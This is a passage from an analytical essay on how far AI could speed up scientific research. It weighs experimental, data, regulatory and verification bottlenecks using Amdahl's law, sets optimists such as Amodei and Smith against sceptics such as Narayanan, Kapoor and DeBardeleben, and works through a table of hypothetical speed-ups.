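Biology is much slower. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, who used to work in the field, gives rough estimates that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, those on animals months or more, and those on people often years. There are better data for drugs. In 2021 the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, estimated that a successful drug takes 10.5 years on average from its first human trial to approval.

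Astronomy is harder to place because f varies widely between projects. For the fourth year of observations with the James Webb Space Telescope, astronomers asked for about 78,000 hours, roughly nine times what was available. An AI that writes better proposals can't add hours to the schedule. But telescopes have filled large public archives, and a project that only reanalyses old images could consist almost entirely of thinking.

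Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, suggests drawing each problem as a pie chart of its bottlenecks, with separate slices for insight and for routine work such as cleaning data. AI can speed up both, so f should include both. This makes f larger than most people would guess from how often scientists have new ideas.

### Data, regulation and checking

In some fields the data needed to settle a question don't exist. Amodei's example is particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. He also points out that nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, so even a very powerful AI would extend such forecasts only slightly.

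In the industry estimate, regulators' final review takes only about 1.3 of the 10.5 years of drug development, and trials take the rest. Amodei thinks trials involve too much bureaucracy, but he attributes much of their length to drugs that barely work. Halving a drug's benefit roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs to detect it. Drugs that work very well can be tested and authorised much faster. Regulators authorised the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. An AI that designed much better drugs would therefore shorten trials even if the rules stayed the same.

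Human checking can slow down even mathematics. If AI writes a proof in a week and specialists then take a year to understand it, a faster prover would save almost no time. Mathematics belongs among the fastest-advancing fields only if mathematicians accept a computer's check as enough. So far they have wanted to read the important proofs themselves, as the unpaid review of the Exponential Time Hypothesis result shows.

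### Choosing the question

An AI that can answer any question someone gives it may still be bad at choosing questions. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) argues that choosing questions is the main ability current systems lack. People usually decide what the problem is, which quantities matter and what counts as success. The model then searches within those limits, so making it faster does not help if the question is badly posed.

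When two explanations of a disease predict the same result for every test a laboratory can run, researchers have to notice that they need a new kind of measurement. Proposing more explanations or repeating the same tests won't help. Yang and colleagues want to train models to make such decisions, such as recognising that a surprising result is only an instrument fault, adding a variable that everyone had left out, and abandoning a question that nobody can answer yet. They propose a design for this but don't claim to have built a system that can do it in every field.

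Poor choices waste far more time in some fields than in others. A mathematician who pursues a bad idea with AI loses an afternoon of computing, while a biologist can lose a year of animal experiments.

### Amodei's and Smith's optimistic cases

Amodei accepts that all these limits exist and still expects very fast progress in biology. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and runs as millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks we should estimate the marginal return to intelligence in each field, meaning how much more progress the field would make if intelligence increased and nothing else did. His argument that the return is high in biology goes like this:

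1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR.
2. A very small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments.
3. Many of the discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.
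4. Most of them don't depend on one another, so an AI could work on many at once.

Amodei concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least 10 times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up requires thinking to make up at least 90% of the original research time, even if AI cuts thinking time to zero. That share is hard to reconcile with the durations Amodei gives for experiments. He answers that new tools would change the experiments themselves, so the share of time they take wouldn't stay fixed. This is reasonable, but the CRISPR example supports it less than it seems to. Around 2005, biologists worked out CRISPR's function when they found that its sequences matched viral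 DNA in public databases. A genius in 1987 would have had far fewer viral sequences to search, so part of the 25-year delay came from a lack of data.

Other readers find Amodei too cautious. *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks he describes.

Noah Smith says in Noahpinion that as countries train more scientists, the scientists' average ability falls. He cites a 2024 estimate that the growth of American research lowered average ability among researchers by 37% to 53%. By contrast, he argues that companies can add AI researchers just by building data centres, and that each one can read the whole literature and borrow methods from distant fields. Bensinger saw much the same benefit in having all the sciences at once. Smith also expects AI to remove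 the delay between an experiment and the theory that explains it, or at least to cut it by a factor of ten.

The delay is often short, though, as Smith himself says. Watson and Crick needed about a year to work out the structure of DNA once the data existed. If theory takes one year in a ten-year cycle, removing it speeds up the cycle by only 11%. Smith's argument about numbers is better, because Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, but a field can also advance by running more projects at once. This would help most where scientists have already collected more data than they can analyse, because elsewhere every extra project needs its own equipment and samples.

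Smith concedes that some essential task may still need people, perhaps long-term conceptual thinking. He would bet against this lasting much longer but admits it might.

### The sceptical cases

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists speed limits at every stage from invention to widespread use. Factories had to reorganise before they gained much from electric power, and self-driving cars took decades because they had to learn on real roads. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

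*How AI could slow scientific progress* argues that progress has slowed even though the number of published papers doubles every 12 years and research spending by the seven largest funders rose fourfold between 2000 and 2021. It compares using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a motorway when the delay is at a toll booth.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the claim that AI will spread slowly and the idea of strict speed limits. The argument for slow spread seems weaker for science than for the economy, because a discovery counts once other specialists accept it, which can happen long before a factory or hospital changes how it works. Medicine is the main exception, because a clinical trial is both part of the discovery and a step towards using it.

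DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos, asks what would still be scarce even if AI spread quickly and were better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work that a computer can do. His answer is good choices about what to study, access to the physical world, evidence strong enough to support a claim, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. He imagines AI agents proposing 10,000 materials for an extreme environment. Simulations reduce these to 40, the programme chooses six to make, and the instrument's schedule has room for only two, however many more materials the agents propose.

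DeBardeleben also raises the best objection to his argument, which is that capable agents should make choosing and checking easier too, since both involve reasoning. He replies that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made, or the authority to accept a risk on the public's behalf. The reply is convincing about measurements but less convincing about authority, because an institution could delegate more decisions if it came to trust the system. DeBardeleben has an interest in the answer, since he concludes that national laboratories like his own will become more valuable, but his reasoning about measurements holds regardless of that interest.

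### Whether the slow share can shrink

Optimists mainly reply that robots will run the experiments, that simulations will replace many of them, and that AI will choose better ones. Each of these changes would reduce the time spent on work other than thinking, and so increase f.

Yang and colleagues describe GALILEO, a system in which AI chooses experiments and robots run them to develop peptides (short chains of amino acids) as possible drugs. The robots make the peptides, check their quality, apply them to cells and photograph the results, which the system uses to design the next batch. Over five rounds, it dropped some design elements, brought several back in the fourth round, and combined the most useful ones in the fifth. Two of the resulting peptides worked on organoids, small clusters of tissue grown from patients' cells. One reached half its full effect at a concentration of 18.9 micromolar,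 and the other, which has a different target, at 0.74 micromolar.

These are measures of potency, not of how much time the robots saved. People can still carry out the more specialised tests, including those on patients' tissue and in live animals. The five rounds also had to happen in order, since each depended on the results of the one before.

In this invented example, the 100-week project has 30 weeks of thinking and 70 weeks of experiments. The experiments run in five rounds, each with 10 weeks of cell growth and 4 weeks of handling. AI makes the thinking 10 times faster in every row of the table.

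| Change to the experiments | Weeks of experiments | f after the change, before AI speeds up thinking | Total weeks with AI | Speed-up over the original 100 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0.30 | 73 | 1.4 |
| Robots remove all the handling | 50 | 0.38 | 53 | 1.9 |
| Two rounds are enough | 28 | 0.52 | 31 | 3.2 |
| Both | 20 | 0.60 | 23 | 4.3 |
| Experiments take a tenth of the time | 7 | 0.81 | 10 | 10 |

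In this example, choosing experiments well saves more time than using robots, because each skipped round saves the weeks of waiting as well as the work. Amodei's tenfold speed-up would require cutting 70 weeks of experiments to 7.

It isn't clear that AI can choose experiments that well. DeBardeleben cites a test in which two automatic methods of ranking hypotheses were both far from reliable. In another study he cites, a system generated ideas for up to 2,000 rounds, but after a few hundred its new concepts got no further from its starting point. It was mostly finding new connections between ideas it already had.

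Simulation has the best record so far. AlphaFold often predicts in minutes a protein structure that might have taken biologists months or years to measure. But few fields have a store of measurements like the one it learned from. DeBardeleben expects good measurements, including old ones, to become more valuable as simulations multiply, because researchers can use them to check where the simulations can be trusted.

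Automated laboratories also suit some sciences much better than others. DeBardeleben thinks they help most where researchers can standardise samples, procedures and instruments, and much less where a field depends on unique observations, field trips or very large facilities. Yao, Xu and colleagues likewise find in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that such laboratories remain specialised. Robots could therefore bring parts of chemistry and cell biology closer to the pace of mathematics while leaving ecology, geology and much of astronomy further behind.
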